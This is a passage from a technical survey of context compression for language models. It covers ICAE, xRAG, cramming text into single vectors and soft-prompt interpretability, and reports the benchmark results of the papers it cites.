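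This near-perfect copying depends on the passage being predictable. When Ge and colleagues compressed 512 random tokens, BLEU fell to 0.2. When they took ordinary passages and replaced every token with the next one in the vocabulary list, BLEU was only 3.5. The slots therefore can't hold 512 arbitrary tokens, and the frozen decoder must fill in much of the text using the language patterns it has learned.

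Answering questions was harder than copying. GPT-4 compared the answers Llama-2-7b-chat gave from the slots with those it gave from the full passage of about 512 tokens.

| Compression ratio | Slots better (%) | Full text better (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.6 | 51.6 | 34.8 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 45.4 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 55.8 |

The paper's headline compression ratio is 4, but the slots match the text only at a ratio of 2. In another experiment, Ge and colleagues compressed long texts in pieces and joined the slots. With 2,048 slots made from 8,192 tokens, the model predicted the following text about as well as with 4,096 tokens of uncompressed text. Here too, a slot was about as useful as two tokens of text, even though the decoder could copy four from it. Perhaps the frozen decoder can recite from the slots when given the marker, but can't use them as easily as words for anything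 else. Dong and colleagues found a larger gap of this kind with their system prompts.

Answers based on 128 slots beat answers based on a GPT-4 summary of at most 128 tokens in 34.1% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the slots, because the encoder had trained on the same kind of questions and GPT-4 wrote its summaries without such training.

### Recursion, cached keys and a single vector

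AutoCompressor, also from 2023, handles texts that are too long to process in one pass. It cuts the text into segments and ends each with a few summary tokens. The final vectors of these tokens become part of the input for later segments, so the summaries accumulate. Unlike ICAE, AutoCompressor retrains the model that uses the vectors. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this design with two others, all built on Llama-3.1-8B, on seven kinds of task with long texts. At a compression ratio of 4, the AutoCompressor design averaged 29.3, against 55.6 for the uncompressed model. It scored nearly the same at a ratio of 32 (27.4), which suggests that it made little use of the extra vectors available at the lower ratio.

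500xCompressor keeps ICAE's encoder but gives the decoder the memory tokens' keys and values from every layer, whereas ICAE gives it only their final vectors. It can compress a text into a single position. According to the survey *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), keys and values preserve more than input-layer vectors do at extreme compression ratios. We should expect some advantage, because keys and values also contain many more numbers per position.

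At moderate compression ratios, 500xCompressor's advantage over ICAE is small or absent. In *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained both methods on Llama-3.2-3B with the same data and compressed passages at a ratio of 4. Across six sets of questions, ICAE averaged an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 65.9 and 500xCompressor averaged 64.5. At a ratio of 16, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Position Bias* that 500xCompressor led on Qwen3-4B, with 62 against ICAE's 57. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, Ye and colleagues measured only 17.5 for 500xCompressor, but Tang and colleagues got 44 with the instruction-tuned version of that model at four times the ratio. The low score therefore probably comes from a failed training run rather than a limit of the method.

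xRAG compresses a whole document into one vector and trains almost nothing. Search systems already store an embedding of each document, which they use to find documents similar to a query. xRAG takes this embedding and passes it through a small two-layer network, which converts it into a vector that fits the language model's input. Only the small network learns. The embedding model and the language model both stay frozen. A search embedding mainly has to represent what a document is about, and this turns out to be most of what xRAG preserves.

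### Scores, faithfulness and surviving names

In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) tested xRAG in three ways, alongside LLMLingua, which deletes tokens. Both methods compressed prompts for the same model, Mistral-7B. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, with the compression ratio of the whole prompt in brackets.

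| Test | Full text | No text | xRAG | LLMLingua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.664 | 0.276 | 0.297 (23.3) | 0.306 (3.9) |
| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 0.772 | 0.276 | 0.374 (5.2) | 0.696 (1.1) |
| TriviaQA | 0.773 | 0.590 | 0.691 (13.8) | 0.727 (2.3) |
| GSM8K | 0.477 | 0.440 | 0.336 (8.7) | 0.305 (2.7) |

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document. Giving Mistral the documents as text raises its score by 0.388, and xRAG preserves only 5% of this gain. LLMLingua preserves 8%, although it compresses the text far less, so shortened text can lose nearly as much as a vector. LLMLingua scores much better on the relevant paragraphs, but we can learn little from that score because it removed hardly anything from them.

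On TriviaQA, where Mistral can already answer many of the questions, xRAG preserved 55% of the gain and LLMLingua 75%. On GSM8K, where the methods compressed only the worked examples, Mistral did worse with either method's compressed examples than with no examples.

Łajewska and colleagues also checked whether the answers were faithful to the source. Claude 3 Haiku split each answer into claims and rated how well the original text supported each one. The strongest contrast came from summaries of scientific papers. Their BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to a reference summary, was 0.834 with the full text and 0.803 with xRAG, a drop of 4%, but their faithfulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.39. A summary can resemble the reference because it has the right topic and style, even if the paper doesn't support most of its claims.

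LLMLingua's summaries were more faithful, at 0.62, but its answers on HotpotQA scored 0.45, below xRAG's 0.52. Although the words LLMLingua keeps come from the source, the model may still misinterpret the fragments.

In the third test, Mistral had to write out the text that the vector stood for, and the score was the percentage of the original's named entities (people, places, dates, numbers and so on) that appeared in the result. It was 28% for texts that xRAG had not seen in training and 25% for texts that it had, so xRAG had not simply memorized its training texts. These figures may understate what the vectors contain, since Mistral might be able to use a name to answer a question but not reproduce it on request.

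Using more vectors, one for each sentence, lowered xRAG's HotpotQA score from 0.297 to 0.055. xRAG had been trained mainly on one vector for a passage of several sentences. Łajewska and colleagues therefore retrained its small network, first on single sentences and then on passages with one vector per sentence. The share of entities that Mistral could recover from such passages rose from 13% to 50%. Given only the relevant HotpotQA paragraphs, the retrained version scored 0.462, compared with 0.375 for the original method with one vector. Given all the documents, including irrelevant ones, it still scored only 0.145 with one vector per sentence.

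### Segment boundaries, surprising facts and long strings

xRAG's failures could be due to its extreme ratio, but a much milder method has weaknesses too. The best of the designs that Deng and colleagues compared spaces gist tokens evenly through the text, so that at a ratio of 4 there is one after every four tokens. The keys and values on these tokens then replace the text. With this method, the model scored 60.6 on questions about retrieved passages, against 61.8 without compression, and 40.3 against 41.6 on questions about long documents. But on artificial tests that require the model to find and repeat an exact item, it scored 40.6 against 93.9.

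Deng and colleagues traced the losses to three patterns, one of which occurs at the start of segments. The method compresses a text in segments of about 2,000 tokens, and the model can still attend to the uncompressed tokens of the current segment. At the start of a new segment there are none yet, so the model has only gist tokens to work from. Its predictions are worst there and improve as the segment goes on. On GSM8K, the method normally scored about 51 or 52, whatever the compression ratio, but it scored 32 when the prompt's length made the answer start at a segment boundary.

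Compression also tends to lose surprising facts. The researchers inserted one made-up sentence into a set of documents about a single subject. The sentence attributed a special food either to that subject or to an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a compression ratio of 4, the model recalled the food about 90% of the time in both cases. At a ratio of 8, it recalled 50.7% of the foods attributed to the documents' subject and 35.8% of those attributed to Mr. Tree. In the experiment with made-up numbers, recall was 69.2% and 59.0%. ICAE's failure on random tokens fits this pattern, as does the loss of details mentioned only once in Wingate and colleagues' paragraph about the bakers.

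The third weakness is repeating long exact strings. When the model had to repeat a 32-character identifier, whose pieces are spread over several gist tokens, it often started correctly and then went wrong. Its accuracy on all 32 characters was therefore less than half its accuracy on the first four. The uncompressed model was about equally accurate at any length, because once it has found the string it only has to keep copying.

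Deng and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama to rebuild the text from the gist tokens, to test whether the tokens still contained the lost details. It recovered 77.3% of the text's tokens at a compression ratio of 4, 39.9% at 8 and 10.0% at 32. This suggests that, at least at high ratios, the gist tokens probably don't contain the details, so a better model couldn't recover them either.

Two changes to training together raised the exact-recall score from 40.6 to 62.1 at a compression ratio of 4, but only from 11.9 to 13.1 at a ratio of 32. The first required a very small decoder to rebuild the few words just before each gist token from that token. The second gave more weight to words that the model can predict only with the help of earlier segments.

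### Why the vectors lose so much

In an ordinary transformer, each gist token attends to the text independently of the others. Ye and colleagues examined the attention patterns in ICAE and found that many memory tokens attended to the same words, while other words got little attention from any of them. The memory tokens therefore store overlapping content and omit parts of the text.

*Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, namely that memory tokens come to specialize in separate stretches of the text. Both observations could be true if all the tokens share an interest in a few prominent words but differ in what else they attend to. The remedies are similar in any case. *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* restricts each memory token to its own block of text, which spares it from having to learn this division. Ye and colleagues' method, ComprExIT, distributes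 the content by solving an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{t,k} \Pi_{t,k}\,(1 - U_{t,k}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \Pi_{t,k} = \rho_t, \quad \sum_t \Pi_{t,k} = \frac{1}{K}$$

Here $\Pi_{t,k}$ is the amount that text token *t* contributes to slot *k*, and $U_{t,k}$ measures how well the two match. Important tokens have a larger budget $\rho_t$. Each of the *K* slots receives the same total amount, so no part of the text can fill all of them.

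ComprExIT also addresses information loss between layers. ICAE takes its slots from the encoder's last layer, where the vectors mainly serve to predict the next word. When Ye and colleagues built simple compressors from one layer at a time, the last layer worked worst. ComprExIT mixes the vectors from all layers of a frozen model. Using all layers seems to matter more than coordinating the slots. On Llama-3.2-1B, the full method had an average F1 of 66.6, compared with 61.9 without the coordinated distribution, 63.9 with a single middle layer, and 49.4 with only the last layer.

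A better score might only mean that the vectors suit the language model that uses them, so Ye and colleagues trained a new, much smaller decoder from scratch to rebuild the text from the vectors. On a scale where 1 means full recovery and 0 means guessing at random, the decoder scored 0.946 with ComprExIT's vectors and 0.635 with ICAE's, so ComprExIT's vectors do appear to contain more information about the text. However, Ye and colleagues first trained all the methods to predict the next token, without the reconstruction objective that Ge and colleagues used, so the original ICAE might have done better.

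Position numbers are another source of loss. Transformers use them to represent word order, and by default the memory tokens get the numbers that follow the text. Tang and colleagues changed only the position numbers, to fit the layout of the text better, and raised 500xCompressor's F1 at a compression ratio of 16 from about 55 to 62 on Qwen3-4B. The gain on Llama-3.2-1B was about 3 points. Some of the differences between published methods may therefore come from details like this rather than their main ideas.

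Tang and colleagues' own method, SeCo, uses no memory tokens. It picks the text tokens most similar to the user's question and merges every other token into one of these. A single model handles compression ratios of both 16 and 32, because the number of tokens it picks depends on the ratio. With Llama-3.2-1B, SeCo's F1 was 68.5 at a ratio of 16 and 67.1 at 32, while ICAE scored about 44 and 42. But SeCo uses the question during compression and ICAE doesn't. This gives SeCo the advantage that Nagle and colleagues' theory predicts, but makes it unsuitable for documents that a developer compresses once and stores.

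### The highest ratio that matches the full text

The largest effort so far is a family of models called Latent Context Language Models. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-weight encoder together with a decoder, Qwen3-4B, on nearly 400 billion tokens. The encoder processes 1,024 tokens at a time and averages its output vectors in groups of 4, 8 or 16, depending on the model. A small network then converts the averages into input vectors for the decoder.

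Training starts with the small network between encoder and decoder, moves to the encoder, and includes the decoder only later, because training everything at once damaged the models. In early experiments, versions with a frozen decoder did much worse. When trained only on reconstruction, the system rebuilt texts almost perfectly but could do nothing else with the vectors. Training only on next-token prediction gave vectors that were useful but lacked exact details, so the final recipe combines both objectives.

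The original Qwen3-4B scores 45.3 with the full text on the English part of LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents. The compressed version scores 45.6 at a compression ratio of 4, but training had also improved its decoder. A fairer comparison gives the full text to the same retrained decoder, as the table does for LongBench and for RULER, a set of artificial tests that includes finding exact items in texts of 16,000 tokens.

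| Ratio | LongBench English, compressed | Same decoder, full text | RULER, compressed | Same decoder, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| 8 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| 16 | 38.3 | 46.9 | 67.0 | 89.1 |

Compression at a ratio of 4 lowers the score by 1.5 points on LongBench and by less than one point on RULER. The original model scores 93.5 on RULER, so most of the drop from that score came from retraining the decoder. Poor exact recall can therefore be avoided at this ratio, though doing so took far more training than the 3 billion tokens that Deng and colleagues used. At a ratio of 16, compression lowers the RULER score by 22 points.

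Scores on other tasks fell even at a compression ratio of 4. On the Chinese part of LongBench, the score fell from 46.5 to 39.7, perhaps because the training data contained little Chinese. On GSM8K, where nearly every word of a problem can matter, the score fell from 93.3 to 89.2.

Two smaller systems come equally close to full-text performance on questions about documents. On Llama-3.2-3B, ComprExIT had an average F1 of 72.9 at a compression ratio of 4, compared with 73.4 for the full text with a soft prompt trained for the task. It lost 13 points on SQuAD, whose questions ask for specific phrases in a passage, but gained on other sets. Since compression can't add information, those gains probably mean that ComprExIT learned more about the expected answers than the soft prompt did. *LatentPress* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the decoder frozen and trains only a small adapter. It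 matched or exceeded the full text on LongBench questions at ratios of 4 to 8, provided that the training data came from the same domain. It fell behind at a ratio of 16.

The results therefore best support a compression ratio of about 4 for questions about English documents, and up to 8 when the compressor has trained on similar documents. Some papers have far higher ratios in their titles. No general method in these experiments matched the full text at a ratio of 16.

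Deleting entries from the key-value cache can work as well as learned vectors at low compression ratios. KVzip, which removes the entries that matter least for repeating the text, scored 45.3 on English LongBench at a ratio of 4, and its score on the Chinese part did not drop. But it has to process the full text first, and at a ratio of 16 it scored 58.0 on RULER, 9 points below the learned vectors.

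Li and colleagues also kept the original text, so that their model could use high compression ratios without losing access to exact details. The model reads a document compressed at a ratio of 16 and can call a tool that returns the original wording of any 1,024-token piece. The tool substantially improved the model's ability to find exact items. The vectors work like a detailed table of contents, and a person can see which passages the model looked up.

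### Learned codes between words and vectors

*Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) replaces free vectors with a new vocabulary. Training adds a set of codes, called Z-tokens, to a language model's existing vocabulary. The model then compresses a text by generating Z-tokens one after another, and can translate them back into ordinary language. The paper compares this to translation between two languages, one of which the model creates. Its experiments cover reconstruction, continuation, summarization and question answering on six datasets, including Wikipedia and HotpotQA.

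Z-tokens come from a finite list, as words do, so a program can store a compressed text as a short series of numbers, and the same Z-token can occur in two compressed texts. Each Z-token has a learned embedding that, like the vectors of a soft prompt, need not correspond to any word. People can't read Z-tokens without the model, but they could collect all the texts in which one occurs after compression and look for a common meaning.

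A finite list of codes also limits how much information each position can hold. With 4,096 codes, for example, each position would hold at most 12 bits, fewer than the 17 bits of a text token in Llama-3.1-8B. A series of Z-tokens shorter than the original text can therefore preserve it only by exploiting how predictable language is, as a file compressor does. An input-layer vector can hold thousands of times as many bits, but the experiments with ICAE suggest that language models use very little of that capacity.

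## Experiments that rebuild a text from a single vector

The context autoencoder of Ge and colleagues rebuilt passages almost word for word from one vector for every four tokens. That ratio may be limited more by the encoder, which gets a single pass over each text, than by how much a vector can hold. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for the best vector for each text separately, without an encoder. They found that Llama-3.1-8B could rebuild up to 1,568 tokens from one vector at the input layer.

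### Training a vector on one text

The method, called cramming, is prompt tuning with a single training example. It places a random vector *m* in front of a text $t_1, \ldots, t_N$ and adjusts the vector by gradient descent to raise the probability that the frozen model assigns to each token, given *m* and the tokens before it.

To get the text back, the developer gives the model only *m*, and the model generates the text from it. Each text needs its own search, which took Kuratov and colleagues up to 5,000 steps, or 10 to 20 minutes on one GPU for long texts and large models. Even for a text of 1,568 tokens, the vector takes up about a quarter more disk space than the plain text.

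Kuratov and colleagues tried 50 texts at each length and counted a length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. With one vector, the longest successful length was 80 tokens for Pythia-160M, 512 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1,568 for Llama-3.1-8B. Capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B rebuilt 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, 14 times as many as from one.

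Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, found the same effect in shorter texts. Llama-3.1-8B rebuilt all 60 of their English and Spanish passages, which averaged up to 237 tokens, from one vector each. Sastre and Rosá point out that 500xCompressor, which uses an encoder, scored only about 0.6 on word overlap when it compressed texts of similar length into one position, even though that position holds keys and values for every layer. Current encoders therefore don't produce the best vectors that exist for these texts.

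### Counting bits instead of tokens

A model can guess much of a text without any vector, so the number of rebuilt tokens overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues therefore measure information gain, the number of bits by which the vector reduces the model's uncertainty about the text:

$$C_H = \underbrace{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_{<i})}_{\text{without the vector}} \;-\; \underbrace{\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(t_i \mid m, t_{<i})\Big)}_{\text{with the vector}}$$

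If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 without the vector and almost 1 with it, the vector provides about three bits of information about that token. It provides almost none about a token that the model would have predicted with near certainty without the vector.

The researchers compared three kinds of text: novels from Project Gutenberg, which the models had probably seen in training; fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, too late to be in the training data; and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The table gives the longest text that each model rebuilt and the average information gain.

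| Model | Novels | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens, 793 bits | 192 tokens, 777 bits | 139 tokens, 1,108 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens, 2,120 bits | 512 tokens, 2,214 bits | 316 tokens, 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens, 3,292 bits | 1,024 tokens, 3,355 bits | 460 tokens, 3,383 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens, 4,866 bits | 1,568 tokens, 4,769 bits | 792 tokens, 4,541 bits |

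Novels and fan fiction gave nearly the same results, so the models weren't simply recalling books from their training. With random words, Llama-3.1-8B rebuilt only half as many tokens, but the information gain fell by just 7%. In the Llama models, a vector seems to have a fixed capacity in bits, enough for a long predictable text or a short unpredictable one. When a text was too long to rebuild, the vector still reduced the model's uncertainty about it by about the same number of bits. The Pythia models fit this account less well, because their information gain was higher for random words than for novels.

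A vector's usable capacity is much smaller than its nominal size. For Llama-3.1-8B, that capacity is 4,866 bits, about 7% of the 65,536 bits used to store the vector's numbers.

### Why 99% accuracy can produce almost no text

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding text before each prediction. Suppose a text begins "It was the best of times" and the model's first word is "The". With teacher forcing, this counts as one error, and the next test is whether the model predicts "was" after "It". When the model writes freely, it has to continue from its own "The" and may never produce the rest of the text.

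Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy in *Progressive Cramming*. With vectors for 1,568-token texts, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing, but only 0.4% matched when it wrote freely. It got the first two tokens of every text wrong, and errors that early do the most damage in free writing because every later token depends on them. In another run, teacher-forced accuracy was 99.96%, less than one wrong token per text on average, yet only 40% of the tokens matched in free writing.

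The first tokens are probably hardest because the model has little or no earlier text to help it beyond the vector. They also make up a tiny part of the loss, which covers 1,568 tokens. Tarasov and colleagues tripled the weight of the first two tokens. The first token was then wrong in 28% of the texts, down from 100%, but the second was still wrong in 96%, and when the model wrote freely, it matched only 1.5% of the tokens.

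Errors can't spread in this way if the model writes all tokens at once. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, trained two vectors, *e* and *m*, and used one copy of *e* followed by copies of *m* as the entire input. Llama-3.1-8B rebuilt up to 724 tokens of a novel in a single pass with at least 99% accuracy, without receiving any of the text or its own earlier output. The method needed two vectors, because in tests on Llama-3.2-1B one repeated vector could not reliably produce even two tokens.

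### Growing the text one token at a time

Progressive cramming removes the last errors by starting with one token of the text and adding the rest one at a time. It trains a vector until the model predicts the first token correctly, then adds the second token and keeps training the same vector until the model predicts both, and so on. Training stops if the model still gets any token wrong after 1,000 steps on the newest token, or after 10,000 steps in total.

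On 50 excerpts from novels, Llama-3.1-8B rebuilt an average of 1,438 tokens without error from a single vector. The information gain was 4,391 bits, or about 3.05 bits per token. Choosing a token from Llama's vocabulary with no other information would take 17 bits, so most of the information needed to rebuild the text comes from the model's knowledge of language.

Tarasov and colleagues also found that new tokens tended to take more training steps when they were more surprising to the model without a vector. The rank correlation was 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was positive in all 50 excerpts.

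These texts were perfect only under the calculation used in training. The main results list 100% accuracy for free writing too, but an appendix reports 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary software. Training stops as soon as the correct token scores slightly higher than the next best. Ordinary generation performs the same sums in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can put another token first. Generating with the training calculation recovered most of the lost text. Training until each correct token scored clearly higher than the next best also helped. A strict version of this rule made free writing perfect but reduced the average length to 700 tokens.

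The 1,438-token result also depends on the search, so it is not an upper limit. When Tarasov and colleagues also trained the vector to keep the model's early activations close to those for ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,795 tokens and an information gain of 5,605 bits. A different change to the loss raised the number of tokens slightly but halved the information gain, to 2,141 bits. This can happen because exact copying requires only that the correct token be the most probable one, while information gain also depends on how probable it is.

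### How capacity depends on the model

Tarasov and colleagues tested the effect of depth by keeping only a model's first few layers and briefly retraining what was left. The table shows how many tokens a single vector could then store.

| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | not tested |
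| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | not tested | 1,438 |

Capacity mostly grows with depth. The exception is SmolLM2, which stored more with 4 or 8 layers than with all 24, perhaps because only the shortened versions had the extra training. Capacity also grew with width in 8-layer versions of three SmolLM2 models, which had embeddings of 576, 960 and 2,048 numbers and stored 42, 85 and 429 tokens respectively. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that larger models store more at any given depth, but this doesn't hold across model families, since SmolLM2-1.7B stored more than Qwen3-8B when both had 2 or 4 layers.

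A prefix with trained vectors at every layer stores more text than a single vector at the input. With a prefix one position long, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4,096 tokens perfectly under teacher forcing, about ten times as many as with progressive cramming. That prefix had 16 times as many trainable numbers as the input vector.

### Many vectors for one text

Many different vectors can make a model produce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues trained 32 vectors for one 64-token text, each from a different random starting point. The vectors were often no more similar to one another than to vectors for other texts. The model also always made errors at some points on the straight line between two of these vectors.

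Even vectors with the same starting point ended up far apart. Tarasov and colleagues varied only the learning rate and compared vectors that all rebuilt the same text perfectly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors' information gain differed by about 1%, but two of them were typically 1.5 times as far from each other as from their starting point. The cosine between the directions they had moved was 0.18, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

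This makes it hard to train an encoder to produce crammed vectors. *CoRoVA* (2025), a study of code completion, reports a failed attempt. The network could memorize a small set of texts and their vectors, but it did not generalize to new texts. Small changes to a crammed vector often made the model write something completely different. Tarasov and colleagues got a similar result when they looked for a set of 256 directions that could serve for all texts. With one such set, SmolLM2-1.7B rebuilt an average of 742 tokens of the 50 excerpts used to find the set, but an average of only 9 tokens of 50 new excerpts.

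The vectors from which a model can rebuild a text may still form a connected region. With their one-pass method, Mezentsev and Oseledets also found that reconstruction failed along straight lines between two solutions, but they could train slightly curved paths, at most 1.2 times as long, along which the model kept rebuilding the text. They take this as a hopeful sign for encoders. Nobody has shown that the same holds for ordinary cramming, where the model writes one token after another.

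### What a crammed vector does to the model

If a crammed vector represented a text in the way the model normally does, adding it to the same text should do little harm. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. They trained a vector for each passage and placed it before the passage's ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. These scores include only cases in which the model could rebuild the text perfectly from the vector, so failed compression can't explain the drop.

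The effect was more dramatic on MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the model had to write its answer after five worked examples.

| What the researchers did | Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| No vector | 63.2% |
| Added a random vector | 62.7% |
| Compressed the worked examples | 48.1% |
| Compressed the examples and the question | 0% |

In the last case, the model gave no valid answers. The random vector barely lowered the score, so an unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain the 15-point loss from compressing the examples. But the random vector is a poor control for the collapse to zero, because the model must still have had the question as text to score 62.7%, whereas in the last case the question was in the vector. That vector had also been trained to make the model recite the prompt, so the model may have done that instead of answering.

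### Tracing the damage to the early layers

Crammed vectors receive between 20% and 60% of the total attention in some middle layers, which leaves less for the text. This alone doesn't seem to explain the damage, because the first token of an ordinary text also receives a large share, about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B, and does no harm.

Tarasov and colleagues therefore tested the cause directly, with a method called attention knockout. In selected layers, they stopped all other tokens from attending to the crammed vector and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then checked whether the model could still rebuild the text and how well it did on HellaSwag.

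Blocking one of the earliest layers made the model much worse at rebuilding the text, but its HellaSwag accuracy did not fall and sometimes rose. Blocking any one of the late layers, where the vector receives the most attention, barely affected either result.

They also blocked several layers at once. When they worked from the first layer up, blocking only the first several of Llama's 32 layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, but the model could no longer rebuild the text properly. When they worked from the last layer down, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern.

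The vector therefore both delivers the text and disrupts other work in the early layers. A plausible explanation is that it shifts the representations of all the following tokens there, and every later layer uses the shifted versions. The heavy attention in later layers would then be a side effect. The experiment does not show what the vector changes in the early layers, or whether a different vector could deliver the text without the disruption.

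### Storing a text and understanding it

Since the model can write out the whole text, the vector and the model together must contain every fact in it, but the model may not be able to use a fact without first writing it out. Sastre and Rosá could not get their models to use the stored texts for anything except reconstruction, and think other uses may require fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues found similar evidence in their system-prompt experiments, where vectors trained only for reconstruction mostly did worse than no prompt.

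A model can rebuild a text from a single vector without understanding language. Tarasov and colleagues replaced the weights in all of SmolLM2-1.7B's transformer layers with random numbers and kept only its trained embeddings and output layer. A crammed vector still made this model produce 148 tokens correctly, compared with 335 for the intact model. The intact model may well use its knowledge of language to store the additional tokens, but exact reconstruction alone is not evidence that it does.

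Some results suggest that the vectors are related to a text's meaning. Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, applied the two-vector method to texts, their paraphrases and versions with typing errors. In two-dimensional plots, the *m* vectors for versions of the same text tended to lie close together, but the *e* vectors showed this pattern only weakly. The researchers then tried to make *e* match an ordinary sentence embedding, which represents a text's meaning. A weak constraint left the two unrelated, and a strong one prevented the model from rebuilding the text well. It worked better to require only that similar texts have similar *e* vectors. The vectors then reflected meaning more closely, with no loss of accuracy in rebuilding the text, but the experiment did not test whether the model could answer questions from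 them.

Tarasov and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can use the content of a vector. They had SmolLM2-1.7B rebuild a 32-token passage from a vector and then keep writing. A judge model found the continuation coherent in 8 of 16 cases, and in 10 of 16 when training had also kept the model's activations close to those for ordinary text. Both kinds of vector rebuilt the passage equally well. The sample is very small, and the model had already written out the passage before continuing it, so it may have relied on those words rather than on the vector.

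*GradMem* (2026) stores a text for later use by writing it into memory vectors over a few gradient steps that reduce a reconstruction loss, instead of encoding it in one pass. The loss measures how much of the text is still missing, so each step can correct what the previous one left out, which a single encoder pass can't do. A low loss shows only that the model can reproduce the text, so a developer who wants answers from the vectors still has to test the answers.

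## Attempts to match learned vectors to their nearest words

The vectors in a soft prompt lie in the same space as the embeddings of ordinary words, so an obvious way to interpret them is to look up the word closest to each one. Researchers have done this since the first paper on prompt tuning, but the words they find are a poor guide to how the vectors affect the model.

### Looking up the closest word

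Nearest-word projection replaces each vector $P_i$ of a soft prompt with the vocabulary entry whose embedding is most similar to it:

$$\mathrm{proj}(P_i) = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(P_i, E_w)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $E_w$ is the embedding of the word (or token) *w*. Similarity can be measured by cosine, dot product or closeness in Euclidean distance. Cosine ignores the length of the vectors, while the dot product favours words with long embeddings, so the choice can change the result. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0) and "great" has (3, 1). For the learned vector (1.2, 0.1), the nearest word is "good" by cosine and Euclidean distance, but "great" has the larger dot product, 3.7 against 1.2.

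The projection always returns a word, even if no word is close. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes four vectors that replace the instruction "Be concise." in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The vectors closed 97% of the gap, measured by KL divergence, between the model's answers with and without the instruction. Their nearest words were "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became", each with a cosine of about 0.09. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, and each embedding has 2,560 numbers. If the embeddings point evenly in all directions, a random vector would also have a cosine of about 0.09 with its nearest word, so these matches may be due to chance.

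### Word clusters and apparent nonsense

In the first results, which looked more promising, Lester and colleagues found that the five words nearest each vector in their T5 soft prompts were often closely related to each other. One vector was closest to "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another to "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space did not have such clusters. The soft prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had many neighbours such as "science" and "engineering", and about a fifth of the questions are about nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggest that the vectors prepare the model for a subject area.

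The possible answers to a task also turned up among the nearest words. Vectors that started from the embeddings of those answers may not have moved far during training. But the answers also appeared when the vectors started from random numbers or common words, so training must have moved the vectors toward them. In these cases, the same answer was often close to several vectors.

However, the nearest words did not form an instruction when read in order. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the nearest words for five BoolQ soft prompts, each made of 100 vectors, for the smallest T5. They are mostly Romanian words and fragments, such as "diferenta" and "spalat", with "yes" appearing many times. The best soft prompt answered 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 38% without a prompt. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model always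 answered "no" without the soft prompt and always "yes" with it. The repeated "yes" may therefore reflect what the vectors did, even though nobody could have worked out the task from the nearest words.

One can test a translation directly by giving the model the nearest words instead of the learned vectors. Patel and colleagues report that this removes all of the soft prompt's benefit.

### Soft prompts that match any text

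Nonsense at least warns people not to rely on it. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can also form a clear sentence that has nothing to do with the soft prompt's task. Their hypothesis is that, for any model, task and prompt length *L*, there is a small number Δ such that every text *t* of *L* tokens has a soft prompt $\tilde{P}$ with

$$\big|\ell(\tilde{P}) - \ell(P^*)\big| < \Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{proj}(\tilde{P}) = t.$$

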